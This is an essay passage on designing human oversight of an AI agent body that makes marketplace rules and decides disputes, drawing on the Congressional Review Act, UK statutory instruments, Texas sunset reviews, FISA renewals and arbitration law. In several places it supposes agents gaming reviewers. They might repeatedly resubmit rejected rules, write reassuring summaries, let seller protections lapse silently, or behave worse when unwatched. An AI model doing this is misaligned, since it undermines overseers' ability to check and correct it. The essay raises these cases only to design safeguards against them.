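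Congress created a replacement in 1996 that satisfies *Chadha*. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses before the rule can take effect. Members then have about 60 days to introduce a resolution of disapproval, as the Congressional Research Service's *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning* (2026) explains. After 20 days, 30 senators can force the resolution out of committee. For 60 days of Senate session, a simple majority can bring it to a final vote, whereas most other bills need 60 votes if opponents try to block them. If both houses pass the resolution and the president signs it, the rule is void.

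The president's signature is the difficult part to get, because the president runs the administration that made the rule. The totals for each presidency in Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025) add up to 59 disapprovals passed by Congress by December 2025, of which presidents vetoed 17. The other 42 became law, 22 of them in 2025. President Trump signed 38 of the 42, while President Obama vetoed all five he received.

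One more resolution became law in 2026, bringing the total to 43, according to the National Archives' *Public Laws* (2026), whose list runs to 23 November. It passed the Senate 50 to 49 and ended a 20-year ban on mining near a wilderness area in Minnesota, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mining Ban Near Minnesota Wilderness Area Repealed by Senate* (2026). The total may soon change again, since Newsroom America listed another resolution, on pollution from ships in Californian ports, for the Senate floor on 2 December.

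Disapprovals cluster after a change of government because they need the president's signature. For a few months, a new president and a friendly Congress can reject rules that the previous president's agencies made. The act's *lookback* provision also gives Congress a fresh review period for any rule that arrived in roughly the last 60 working days of the previous session. One disapproval became law in 2001, 16 in Trump's first term, three under President Biden and 22 in 2025, and most of them targeted an outgoing administration's rules. Democrats will take control of Congress after the 2026 midterms, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Implications of the Midterms for the Congressional Review Act* (2026) says the act may take on a different role. Congress may well pass more disapprovals of current rules, but Trump can veto them, and an override needs two-thirds of both houses.

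The marketplace could easily recreate this problem. If a rejection needs the consent of the executive who runs the agent body and whose bonus depends on its output, that executive is in much the same position as a president asked to reject the work of the president's own agencies. The reviewers need to be able to veto rules without the consent of anyone responsible for them.

### The review window and the power to force a decision

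A review window should count only time in which people can work. Britain's 40-day window excludes parliamentary breaks of more than four days, and the Senate's 60-day window includes only days on which it sits. An agent body works through weekends and holidays, so a five-day window that opens on Christmas Eve could close before any reviewer returns. The marketplace could instead count reviewers' working days and pause the count whenever the queue is longer than they can clear. Unread rules would then wait for review instead of taking effect, so the veto would work more like ratification as reviewers fall behind.

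A long period for objections need not delay harmless rules. In the EU, a delegated act can take effect early if Parliament and the Council both tell the Commission that they will not object. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with an agent's rule could also let it take effect early.

When the period for disapproving a rule starts also matters. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* reports that nine of the 22 disapprovals that year departed from the usual procedure. Six concerned land-use plans that the Bureau of Land Management had never sent to Congress because it did not regard them as rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress, decided in 2025 that they were rules, which started the period for disapproval. The oldest plan dated from 2022. The other three disapprovals concerned permission for California to set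 its own vehicle emission standards. The GAO and the Senate's adviser on procedure both concluded that these decisions were not rules, but Congress rejected them anyway.

Larkin (2024), in *The Return of the Congressional Review Act*, argues that a rule cannot be in effect if the agency never submitted it to Congress. That gives agencies a strong reason to submit everything. But The Regulatory Review warns that Congress could now overturn decisions from as far back as 1996 on which people have long relied. An agent body can avoid this problem if the program that applies its rules refuses any rule without a record of submission. An unsubmitted rule then never takes effect, so nobody comes to rely on it. As with fines, a rule should be defined by its effect on people, or the agents could avoid review by calling a rule "guidance" or a "technical setting".

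A right to object has little effect if someone else decides whether the objection is considered. Fifty-two MPs could not get a debate on the gender recognition order, while 30 senators can get a disapproval resolution out of committee even if its chair opposes the move. In the marketplace, any one reviewer should be able to pause a rule before it takes effect, and a panel of three could then decide by majority whether to reject it. If the panel doesn't reach a decision, the rule should be rejected. Otherwise, rules that reviewers had objected to would take effect whenever the panel was too busy to consider them.

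The time allowed for a veto sometimes runs out for a good reason, such as a lack of support for the veto. In June 2026 the Senate's 60 days ran out on a resolution against a management plan for a national monument in Utah. Grand Canyon Trust, a conservation group that opposed the resolution, celebrated this as a defeat for the resolution's sponsor, who would now need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. A list of rules in force doesn't show whether a rule survived because its opponents lacked support, which is a test of sorts, or because nobody read it. The company should therefore record who read each rule and for how long.

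### Amending a rule, and bringing it back

With a few exceptions, British MPs and peers can only accept or reject a statutory instrument, not amend it, and they hesitate to reject 50 pages of regulations over one bad paragraph. Lord Newby, a witness quoted in UK Parliament's report, called the arrangement "a pretty fair charade". Other witnesses defended it, arguing that delegation is supposed to save Parliament's time and that members who could amend instruments might reopen arguments they had lost when the original Act passed. The committee wanted ministers to withdraw faulty instruments and bring back better ones, and did not propose a power to amend.

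The committee's approach works better for agents than for ministers. A department may need months to redraft a regulation, but an agent can do it in minutes, so rejecting a marketplace rule with written reasons causes little delay. Letting reviewers rewrite rules would be slower and riskier, since a small change in wording may conflict with other rules they haven't read. Reviewers could still be allowed to correct a number or delete a clause, with software checking the result. The company should also limit each rule to one subject, so that agents cannot attach a harmful clause to useful ones.

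Because agents can redraft rules easily, they can also keep resubmitting a rejected rule until a tired reviewer lets it through. The UK allows a government to bring back a revised instrument after a defeat, and the EU also permits a second attempt. After Parliament rejected the rules on the investor information sheet by 602 votes to 4, the Commission revised them and Parliament let the new version stand. In the US, an agency may not reissue a rejected rule in "substantially the same" form, or make a new rule that is substantially the same, unless Congress specifically authorises it.

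It is unclear how much that phrase covers, because the act does not define it and courts have rarely considered it, as Guillén (2026) notes in *Appeals court to reconsider key Congressional Review Act prohibition*. The leading case began in 2017, when Congress rejected a large set of privacy and security rules from the Federal Communications Commission, including a duty to report data breaches. In 2024 the commission issued new rules that covered only data breaches. A panel of the Sixth Circuit appeals court upheld them in August 2025 because they resembled only one part of what Congress had rejected, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The full court has since agreed to rehear the case and set argument for 21 October 2026, according to *In WLF Victory, Sixth Circuit Agrees to Reconsider Case* (2026) by Washington Legal Foundation, which filed a brief against the rules.

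Both readings cause problems. On the panel's reading, an agency can split a rejected package into parts and bring them back one at a time. If the phrase instead covers every part of a package, one vote could permanently stop an agency from regulating several subjects, including some that Congress did not object to. Limiting each rule to one subject avoids much of these problems, because reviewers then know what they have rejected.

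Agents make it harder to judge whether a new rule is essentially the same as a rejected one, since a language model can reword a rule completely without changing what it does. But a marketplace, unlike Congress, has a large record of past disputes on which to test a rule. In an invented example, the reviewers reject a rule that gives sellers three days to contest a refund, and the agents then propose four days. A program applies both versions to 1,000 past disputes and finds that sellers would have missed the deadline in 220 cases under the first version and 205 under the second. Because the outcomes are nearly the same, the software treats the second rule as a resubmission of the first and sends it for ratification with the earlier reasons attached. A ten-day limit, which sellers would have missed in only 30 cases, could go through the ordinary procedure. The method fails for rules on new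 subjects, which have no past cases.

### Why vetoes are rare

A low rejection rate has two common explanations. Overseers may not be reviewing the rules, which leaves rule-makers free to do as they please. Or rule-makers may know what their overseers would reject and never propose it, which is called *anticipatory compliance*. In that case the veto works even if nobody uses it.

The British evidence mostly supports the first explanation. Three timely debates on more than 800 instruments would deter few ministers. Even the lawyers' checks can come late, as when a parliamentary committee spotted a drafting error in housing regulations only two weeks after they had come into force. The UK Parliament's report concluded that without a real risk of defeat or a power to amend, Parliament was doing "little more than rubber-stamping".

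Some British evidence supports the other side. In 2018 Parliament began to sift certain Brexit instruments that ministers wanted to make under the negative procedure. A Commons committee recommended affirmative votes for 11 of the 68 it examined, and a Lords committee for six of 61, with much overlap between the two lists. These recommendations did not bind the government, but by mid-November it had accepted ten of the 17 and refused none. Ministers evidently respond to pressure well short of a rejection. But the government had no majority of its own at the time, which probably made it more accommodating than usual.

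The best evidence that officials anticipate vetoes comes from the last year of the Biden administration. Officials finished its most important rules early in 2024, before the lookback period began on 16 August. For each later rule, the White House office that reviews regulations considered how likely Congress was to reject it. The Regulatory Review counts more than 100 major rules that agencies issued during the lookback period without a court-ordered deadline, and Congress rejected only two of them. Congress rejected 13 rules in total in the ordinary way, and the other 11 either had a court-ordered deadline or had not gone through the office's review. Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the analysis, ran the office at the time and has an interest in its success. Congress also had limited time, which would have kept the number of rejections low even if officials had been careless.

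These officials mainly planned around a date. The limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power plants escaped disapproval under the act because they came early, and there is no sign that officials softened them to please Congress. The threat of a veto may therefore not be enough to improve rules. A rule-maker who expects a veto can write a better rule, but it can also find a time or a form in which the veto won't apply.

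A third explanation, that the veto is too hard to use, fits the American numbers better than the other two. Congress passed six disapprovals in the act's first 20 years. One became law, and President Obama vetoed the other five. Sixteen became law in the following four years because Republicans had gained a president who would sign them, not because agencies were writing worse rules. The British government's control of the Commons timetable also makes the veto hard to use. Balla, Dooling and Perez study introductions, cosponsorship and votes as well as enacted disapprovals, and a company should similarly track objections and near misses as well as final vetoes.

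Better evidence could distinguish between these explanations. If rule-makers anticipate objections, their early drafts should contain provisions that they remove before submission, and their internal notes should mention the likely reaction. If nobody checks the rules, outsiders who carefully review a sample of approved rules should find many that deserved rejection. The strongest test would be to remove the veto for a random selection of subjects and see whether the rules on those subjects get worse. Legislatures are unlikely to agree to this, but a company could run the test on its agents.

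### Whether agents would anticipate a veto

Officials fear a veto because it embarrasses a minister in public, wastes months of work and, in the US, may permanently bar further rules on the subject. Let *g* be what a rule-maker gains if a doubtful rule survives, and *c* what it loses if reviewers reject the rule. Proposing the rule is worthwhile whenever the chance of rejection is below *g* / (*g* + *c*). If *c* is nine times *g*, a chance of rejection above 10% is enough to deter the rule-maker. But an agent that can redraft in seconds loses almost nothing from a rejection, so *c* is close to zero and only a rejection rate near 100% would deter it. Even if reviewers rejected 90% of doubtful rules, the agent could submit ten versions and expect one to survive.

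This assumes that the agents want something their reviewers don't, which may be false. Agents told to follow the reviewers' standards might do so without any threat. But they would still need to learn those standards. Officials can learn them from colleagues whose proposals were rejected, whereas agents will not remember last month's rejections unless developers put them in the agents' instructions or use them in training.

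The company can penalize the body for rejected rules. It could bar the body from returning to a rejected subject for three months, or reduce the number of rules it may propose the next week by one for each rejection. But a heavier penalty also gives the agents more reason to get rules past the reviewers without improving them. If reviewers rely on summaries, for example, agents that adapt to vetoes may learn to write more reassuring summaries of the same rules.

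The company running the agents could test whether the prospect of a veto changes the rules they write, an experiment that legislatures would refuse. It could start several copies of the body from the same state, give them the same problems, and tell some that people can veto their rules and others that nobody will. Outsiders would then grade the drafts without knowing what each copy had been told. The company could tell a third group that the reviewers have a veto but are away this week. If this group writes worse rules than agents who expect a review, the veto restrains agents only when they expect one. The result would be less reliable if the agents could tell the experiment from real work.

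### Sorting the marketplace's 200 rules

The marketplace's agents adopt 10,400 rules a year, nearly nine times the number of statutory instruments that Parliament used to scrutinise, and the company has ten reviewers. The rules are shorter than most instruments, and the reviewers, unlike MPs in the governing party, don't owe their jobs to those who wrote the rules. But a procedure that overwhelmed both Houses of Parliament will not work here unless the rules are sorted first.

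Fowler describes a Hansard Society proposal in which a parliamentary committee would sort instruments as they arrive into those that need no further scrutiny and those that need active approval. Currently, the original Act fixes the procedure, sometimes many years in advance. The marketplace could use three classes, all separate from its reserved matters. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Class | Rules a week | Typical rules | If nobody acts | Review time |
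|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified | 20 | New kinds of penalty, rules on new subjects, rejected rules that return | The rule has no effect | 15 hours |
| Vetoable | 60 | Refund deadlines, the ranking of listings | The rule takes effect after five working days | 17.5 hours |
| Unreviewed | 120 | Photograph formats, category names | The rule takes effect at once | None |

The reviewers give each of the 20 ratified rules a full 45-minute review. They spend ten minutes on each of the 60 vetoable rules, which takes ten hours, and choose ten of them for a full review, which takes another seven and a half. That is one rule in six, about the rate at which the Commons committee picked out Brexit instruments. The total is 32.5 hours a week, compared with 150 for reading everything, which leaves time for about 800 disputes instead of 450.

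These controls depend on putting each rule in the right class, so the agents that write the rules should not classify them. Software can classify most rules by checking which settings they change and whether money or access to the marketplace depends on those settings. Doubtful cases should go to the stricter class, and any reviewer should be able to move a rule to a stricter class but not a looser one. Some harmful rules will still look trivial. For example, a new photograph format could shut out sellers with old phones, and a change to category names could move a competitor's products to a page that nobody visits. People therefore need the power to repeal a rule in any class at any time. Giving rules an expiry date would also remove some of the bad ones that people never notice.

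Related rules should reach the reviewers together, even though each needs its own decision. People reject agents' plans more often than their single actions, and five small changes to the refund process may make sense only as parts of a plan to discourage refunds. The company should also expect the sorting to fail if output keeps growing. At 2,000 rules a week in the same proportions, reviewing the ratified and vetoable classes would take 325 hours, more than the reviewers have even if they reviewed no disputes.

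## Making rules and delegated powers expire

Of the 200 rules the marketplace's agents adopt each week, 120 take effect without any person reading them, which adds up to 6,240 a year. Reviewers can repeal any of these rules, but nothing prompts them to look, so a bad rule stays in force until somebody notices it.

A sunset clause ends a rule or power on a set date unless people renew it. If all the human reviewers stopped work, the rules would expire one by one until the agents had none left to apply. This works only if people do the renewing, because agents that can extend their own rules will do so.

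### What should expire

A reviewer can decide in 45 minutes whether to renew a single rule, such as the deadline for contesting a refund, because the question is narrow. The company can also set an expiry date for the body's mandate, which is its authority to make rules and decide disputes. Renewing the mandate requires judging the body's whole record, including decisions that were each defensible but together had bad results.

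Emergency measures should expire soonest, because the agents adopt them in a hurry. If the body freezes all payouts during a wave of fraud, the freeze might expire after 72 hours unless a reviewer extends it. The charter should also limit the total duration, say to 14 days, so that repeated extensions can't keep the measure in force indefinitely. After that, the measure needs ratification like any other new penalty.

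Some rules should have no expiry date, including the limits that people place on the body and the rules that give reviewers access to records. Otherwise, they would lapse if people forgot to renew them, and the sunset clause is meant to guard against that same inattention.

### The Texas record

Texas has put expiry dates on its state agencies since 1977. The law abolishes an agency automatically on its date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, and agencies are typically reviewed every 12 years, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, which carries out the reviews. Its page *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews, which ended 42 agencies and programmes outright (7% of reviews) and another 54 whose work moved elsewhere (9%). The commission also credits the process with $1.1 billion in savings and new revenue, though it has an obvious interest in reporting a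 large figure.

A 7% abolition rate is much higher than the British Parliament's one rejection in 10,000 instruments. Workload explains part of the difference. The commission conducted 24 reviews in the two years before the 2017 legislative session, while Parliament was receiving over a thousand instruments a year. Abolition has also become rarer. *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (Mulverhill, 2017) reports 38 outright abolitions, and there have been only four since. Early reviews may have removed the agencies that were easiest to do without.

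Most reviews change an agency rather than end it. In 2007 the legislature continued 14 agencies, abolished one, and abolished another while transferring its functions, according to the commission's summary of that session. It renewed one more agency for only two years so that the commission could continue evaluating it. A short renewal is useful for a body run by AI agents whose record is doubtful but not bad enough to justify closing it.

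The drawback is that legislators have to pass a bill to save an agency. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that favours smaller government, argues that interest groups use these bills to enlarge agencies, and it wants to remove the "must pass" provision. The marketplace could have the same problem if managers add wider powers for the body to the document that renews its mandate. Renewal should therefore only continue or reduce existing powers, and any new power should need a separate decision.

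### How Congress renews surveillance powers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress gave investigators wider powers to demand business records and to keep tapping a suspect who changes phones. Congress later made it easier to target foreigners suspected of terrorism but not linked to any group. All three powers were originally due to expire at the end of 2005. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists six extensions up to June 2015, including one for about five weeks and another inside a defence spending act. The powers then lapsed for a day before Congress renewed them with new limits, two years after the press had revealed bulk collection of phone records. They expired in March 2020, while Congress was occupied with coronavirus legislation (*Government FISA Authorities Sunset*, 2020). By then, the two powers from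 2001 had lasted more than 18 years instead of the roughly four originally planned.

Section 702 of the same surveillance law has a similar history. It lets intelligence agencies make communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, including their messages to and from Americans. In 2023 lawmakers agreed to add a short extension to the annual defence bill, according to IAPP's *US lawmakers agree to temporary FISA Section 702 extension within NDAA*. The Senate narrowly missed a midnight deadline before renewing the law in 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In April 2026 Congress extended it by ten days and then by 45, the second time with only hours left. CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) called this "a regular ritual".

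By early June a three-year renewal with moderate reforms looked possible. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting intelligence director. Democrats refused to renew the law while Pulte was the choice, and it lapsed on 12 June, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Congress had repeatedly renewed the power under deadline pressure and then let it lapse over an appointment, so both outcomes are little evidence of whether the surveillance was worth having.

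The deadlines did give critics some bargaining power. The 2024 renewal made 56 changes to the programme and wrote into law the FBI's internal procedures for approving searches of Americans' data. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Much of the fall may predate the new law. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) found that supporters and critics disagreed about how to interpret the numbers.

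The marketplace's reviewers should get the records they want before they renew anything, because promises made to win a renewal may not be kept. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported that in April Senator Ron Wyden obtained a deal to declassify a secret court opinion within 15 days of the FISA extension. The opinion had apparently still not appeared by 22 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

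The lapse did not stop the surveillance either. Existing court authorisations remain valid until their own expiry dates, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to restore the power before the new Congress arrives, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, although Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expects that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform it. One plan is to put the power in the defence bill again. The problem with bundling renewals like this is that a member who dislikes the surveillance would have to vote against the whole defence budget to oppose it. The question was still open in mid-November.

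### Expiry dates on regulations in bulk

Texas and Congress set expiry dates for a few large powers. Recent attempts to set them for large numbers of regulations are closer to the problem the marketplace faces, and they have made little progress.

In January 2021, on the last full day of the first Trump administration, the Department of Health and Human Services published a rule that would have made most of the department's regulations expire unless officials assessed them on time, generally every ten years. A county and several non-profit groups sued. The Biden administration postponed the rule and withdrew it in 2022, before it took effect.

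The second Trump administration tried again with energy and environmental rules. The White House's *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* (2025) ordered several agencies to give their regulations conditional expiry dates. Existing rules would expire one year after the agency's sunset rule took effect, unless the agency extended the date. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) was supposed to include every regulation under three statutes, except those the law requires. According to FERC's *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled “Zero-Based Budgeting to Unleash American Energy”* (2025), it chose 53 that it considered outdated, seldom used or duplicative. One had mattered only between 2003 and 2005, and 17 supported parts of a law Congress had already repealed. FERC then removed the date from one of the 53 after a single substantial objection. The others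 were due to expire on 5 December 2026.

FERC's officials had already decided that these rules were useless before giving them expiry dates, so the dates spared them little deliberation. They could have repealed the rules directly. The abstract of *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) says the Department of Energy's version would have let the department extend a regulation any number of times, by up to five years each time. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the department withdrew it in July 2026 and turned to the ordinary procedure with public comment.

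The Nuclear Regulatory Commission went further by setting a list of its rules to expire on 8 January 2027 unless the commission acts, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026). *NRC Sets April 2027 Sunset Date for Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* describes a rule that was kept off that list by objections but later given a date of 8 April 2027. This rule requires applicants to show that a new reactor design could survive the impact of a large airliner. A sunset clause can end the rule without anyone settling the engineering question of whether it is obsolete. Anyone who wants a rule gone only has to prevent its renewal. In the marketplace, the agents could let a rule that protects sellers expire by never mentioning that it is due for renewal.

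### The renewal arithmetic

Suppose every marketplace rule lasts a year, people renew all of them, and each new rule or renewal gets a full 45-minute review.

| Year | New rules a week | Renewals a week | Review hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 150 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | 200 | 400 | 450 |

The ten reviewers have 300 hours a week. In the second year they would have no time for disputes, and in the third they would be 150 hours short each week. Longer terms only postpone the shortfall. With three-year terms, the load reaches 450 hours a week in year seven.

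The review load levels off only if some rules lapse. If people review and renew a share *r* of expiring rules and let the rest lapse without review, the weekly number of reviews approaches 200 / (1 − *r*). If half of the rules lapse each year, it approaches 400, which takes all 300 available hours. If people keep 84%, roughly the share of Texas reviews that did not end in abolition, it approaches 1,250, which takes about 940 hours. Reviewers with that workload would renew rules in bundles without reading them, which would make the sunset clause a formality.

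Expiry dates are most useful for the 120 rules a week that nobody read when they were adopted. When each of these expires, a reviewer could spend ten minutes on it with a year of results available, for a total of 20 hours a week. Rules that pass could be renewed for five years, so second renewals would not begin until year seven. Software should treat the readoption of an expired rule as a renewal. Otherwise, the agents could let a rule on photograph formats lapse on Monday and readopt it on Tuesday without a reviewer reading it.

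### Capping the rules or ending only the mandate

A cap on the number of rules in force stops the growth. If the marketplace allows 5,200 rules, each lasting a year, an average of 100 expire each week. Reviewers fill those 100 places with renewals or new rules, which takes 75 hours a week no matter how many years the system runs. The agents can no longer add 200 rules a week, so they have to decide which ones matter most. They will also be tempted to pack several rules into one, so the cap works only with the one-subject limit. Early repeals need a limit too, because each one frees a place for another rule that somebody must review.

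The expiry dates need to be spread out. At 200 rules a week, the agents would fill the 5,200 places in 26 weeks. If every rule ran for a year, 200 would expire each week in the first half of the second year and none in the second half. If half of the first rules run for a year and the other half for 18 months, 100 will expire every week from the start of the second year. Texas shortens some agencies' terms for the same reason, according to doc.surf's *Sunset Advisory Commission*.

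The company could instead let the rules run indefinitely and put an expiry date only on the body's mandate. Once a year, the reviewers might spend 300 hours examining 200 randomly chosen rules and 450 disputes. That averages less than six hours a week, far less than renewing every rule would take. But the threat to let the mandate expire may not be credible, because closing the body would stop dispute resolution across the marketplace, and managers will renew a mediocre mandate to avoid that. They need a workable alternative, such as a short rulebook written by people and an outside dispute service ready to take over. Giving the powers to make rules, decide disputes and impose fines separate expiry dates would also help, because people could then end one without losing the others.

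A capped rulebook and an annual mandate work well together. The cap keeps the rulebook small enough for reviewers to check each rule, and the mandate review can catch patterns that aren't visible in any single rule.

### Choosing the terms

A twelve-year term suits a Texas agency but would let the marketplace body adopt nearly 125,000 rules between reviews. A term can depend on output as well as time. The mandate might expire after one year or two million disputes, whichever comes first, so that a body that doubles its pace is reviewed sooner. It should also end early if the company replaces the language model behind the agents, because the record would then come from different agents.

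Rules and delegated powers can cause problems shortly before they expire. A seller will not pay for new packing equipment to comply with a rule that may expire in two months, and a body seeking renewal in December has a reason to be lenient in November. The reviewers should announce renewals well ahead of expiry and sample decisions from the whole term. If they run out of time, one fixed two-week extension is reasonable, but a second would start a habit of repeated extensions like the one Congress has fallen into.

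When the agents adopt a rule, they should state in it what it is meant to achieve and how people will measure that. Agreeing on the measure in advance avoids some of the argument that Congress had over its search statistics. At renewal, software can report how often the agents applied the rule, how many of those decisions people reversed, and what sellers complained about. The agents can argue for renewal, but they should not be the only source of evidence. Usage figures can mislead, because a rule that deters fraud may rarely be applied. The company could test an important rule by suspending it for a random group of sellers and comparing the results, provided the harm would be small and easy to repair.

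The charter also has to say what happens to unfinished work when rules or powers expire. Texas gives an abolished agency a year to wind down. If a marketplace dispute takes three days to resolve, about 15,000 are open at any moment. Deciding them by hand would take 5,000 hours, or nearly 17 weeks of all ten reviewers' time. It is more practical to let the agents finish the open cases under the old rules but accept no new ones. Refunds already owed should remain due.

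Ongoing penalties, such as suspensions, need a stricter limit. Section 702 collection can continue for nine months after the law lapses because the court authorised a full year of collection shortly beforehand. An agent body could likewise impose year-long suspensions in its last week of authority, so any suspension should end within, say, 30 days of its underlying rule expiring unless a person confirms it.

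## Hearing appeals from agent arbitration in human courts

A good rule can still produce a bad decision. Suppose a seller on the marketplace delivers a $900 translation at 23:40 local time on the due date. The buyer's city is seven hours ahead, where it is already the next morning, so the buyer claims a refund for lateness. The marketplace's rules don't specify which time zone applies. The agents decide that the buyer's does, and software takes $900 from the seller's balance within seconds. The seller needs a person with the power to reverse the decision, because repealing a rule would not help.

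Arbitration is the obvious model because courts already supervise it, though only lightly. In most courts, the seller would lose this case even if the agents were wrong.

### How courts review arbitration now

In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 governs most commercial arbitration. The losing party has three months to ask a court to vacate, or cancel, the award (the arbitrator's final decision). A court can do this for corruption, fraud, evident bias, or misconduct such as refusing to hear relevant evidence, or because the arbitrator exceeded the powers granted by the parties. An ordinary mistake about the law or the facts is not enough to vacate an award, though a court can correct slips such as an obvious miscalculation. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), the Supreme Court held that an award stands if the arbitrator even arguably interpreted the contract, however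 badly. The law professor David Horton, interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award.

The parties cannot widen these grounds by contract. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and its tenant, Mattel, had agreed that a court should overturn their arbitrator's award if it contained a legal error. The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the FAA allows no grounds beyond those it lists, because fuller review would turn arbitration into a first round of litigation. The decision left room for state law, and later that year California's Supreme Court allowed parties to agree to review for legal error in the state's own courts. A marketplace that wants judges to check how its agents read a contract therefore can't get that review under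 the FAA by writing it into its terms.

English law allows broader appeals. Under section 69 of the Arbitration Act 1996, a party can appeal on a point of law if the other side consents or the court gives permission. For permission, the appellant must show, among other things, that the decision is obviously wrong, or that the question is of general public importance and the decision is open to serious doubt. The court takes the facts as the arbitrator found them. Whose clock governs a deadline is a question of law in England, and since the same terms apply to thousands of sales, the seller would have an arguable case for permission. But parties can exclude this appeal in advance, and Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) notes that most international commercial arbitrations in London do so. Those parties must then rely mainly on section 68, which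 covers serious irregularities that caused substantial injustice.

The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty with more than 170 member states, applies when the winner of an arbitration tries to collect the award in another country. The court there may refuse to enforce the award if, for example, the loser could not present its case, the arbitrator decided issues the parties had not submitted, or enforcement would violate that country's public policy. A refusal doesn't cancel the award, so the winner can try again in another country where the loser has money.

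| Route | What the court can do | Deadline | Does an ordinary legal error count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Cancel or correct the award | Three months | No |
| England, section 68 | Cancel the award or send it back | 28 days | No |
| England, section 69 | Confirm, change or cancel the award, or send it back | 28 days | Yes, with consent or permission |
| New York Convention | Refuse enforcement in that country | Depends on the country | No |

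None of these routes suspends the award automatically. An American court may halt enforcement while it considers a challenge, an English court may order the loser to set the money aside, and a court applying the convention may postpone its decision and require security.

### What narrow review takes for granted

Under narrow review, the parties accept the risk of a mistake in return for a quick and final answer. They choose an arbitrator they trust, often a specialist in their trade. A mistake affects one case, and an arbitrator who makes many will stop getting work.

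The marketplace's sellers chose the model that judges them only by joining. The model also repeats its mistakes. If one dispute in a hundred depends on whose clock counts, the model will decide 50 cases a day, or more than 18,000 a year, by the same misreading. A court that reviews one award at a time and ignores legal errors would uphold all of these awards.

Even the remaining grounds fit agents poorly. Courts look for bias in an arbitrator's connections, such as shares in a party's business. A model's bias might instead be towards the side whose agent writes more fluent English or runs on the same model. A disclosure form could not capture this bias. It would show up only in a comparison of many cases, and the judge has only one award to review. The *Sutter* test is also weak. An agent would pass it almost every time, because a language model can always produce a paragraph that looks like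 an interpretation of the contract.

It is also unclear whether a ruling by agents counts as an award. French law allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator, according to Mayer Brown. The FAA does not address the point. Amy Schmitz, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that the Act basically enforces agreements and awards on their own terms, but she thinks enforcement is questionable if no human signs off on the decision.

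The seller may be better off if the ruling is not an award. The buyer then can't enforce it under the FAA or the convention, and the seller can sue for the $900 for ordinary breach of contract, and a judge will decide the question afresh. However, the marketplace's terms might give the company wide discretion over refunds, which would weaken the seller's claim.

### Human arbitrators accused of using AI

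The first cases concern people who allegedly let AI do their work. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer who had lost an arbitration against Valve, the company behind the game store Steam, asked a federal court in California in April 2025 to vacate the award. LaPaglia argued that the arbitrator had outsourced the job to AI. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator issued the award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays, and LaPaglia alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip.

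The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reproduces the arguments. The award contained claims that neither side had made, including that the children's game Roblox had done well with horror elements. A law clerk for LaPaglia's lawyers also asked ChatGPT whether a human wrote that passage, and it answered that AI probably had. This is weak evidence because chatbots are unreliable at recognising machine-written text. Valve responded that the petition itself attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that did not contain it.

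A federal judge dismissed *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* on 9 December 2025 because the amount in dispute did not exceed $75,000, the threshold for a federal court to hear this kind of case. The judge did not decide whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether it would have mattered. The dismissal is the latest item on Law360's page for the case. The same threshold would keep nearly every marketplace dispute out of federal court, so sellers would have to try a state court over sums too small to cover a lawyer's fee.

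The Quebec Superior Court did reach the merits in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, decided in April 2026. An arbitrator had dismissed a clinic's claim against a health authority for 1,225,000 Canadian dollars because it missed a 90-day deadline. Every legal authority cited in the award was fictitious. The court cancelled the award and ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator within 60 days. Mayer Brown describes this as the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning.

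The court annulled the award because it found that the arbitrator had delegated the decision. It inferred this from the false citations, on the balance of probabilities and without expert evidence. It rejected the argument that the award was wrong, since an error of law is not a ground for annulment in Quebec either. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, gave a trade publication a different account, and described writing the reasoning and then asking a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities.

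The Quebec ruling protects a party's right to the decision-maker it agreed to. Sellers who agreed to be judged by agents are getting that decision-maker, so the ground that succeeded in Quebec would not help them. They would need to appeal on the ground that the decision itself was bad, which arbitration law mostly does not allow.

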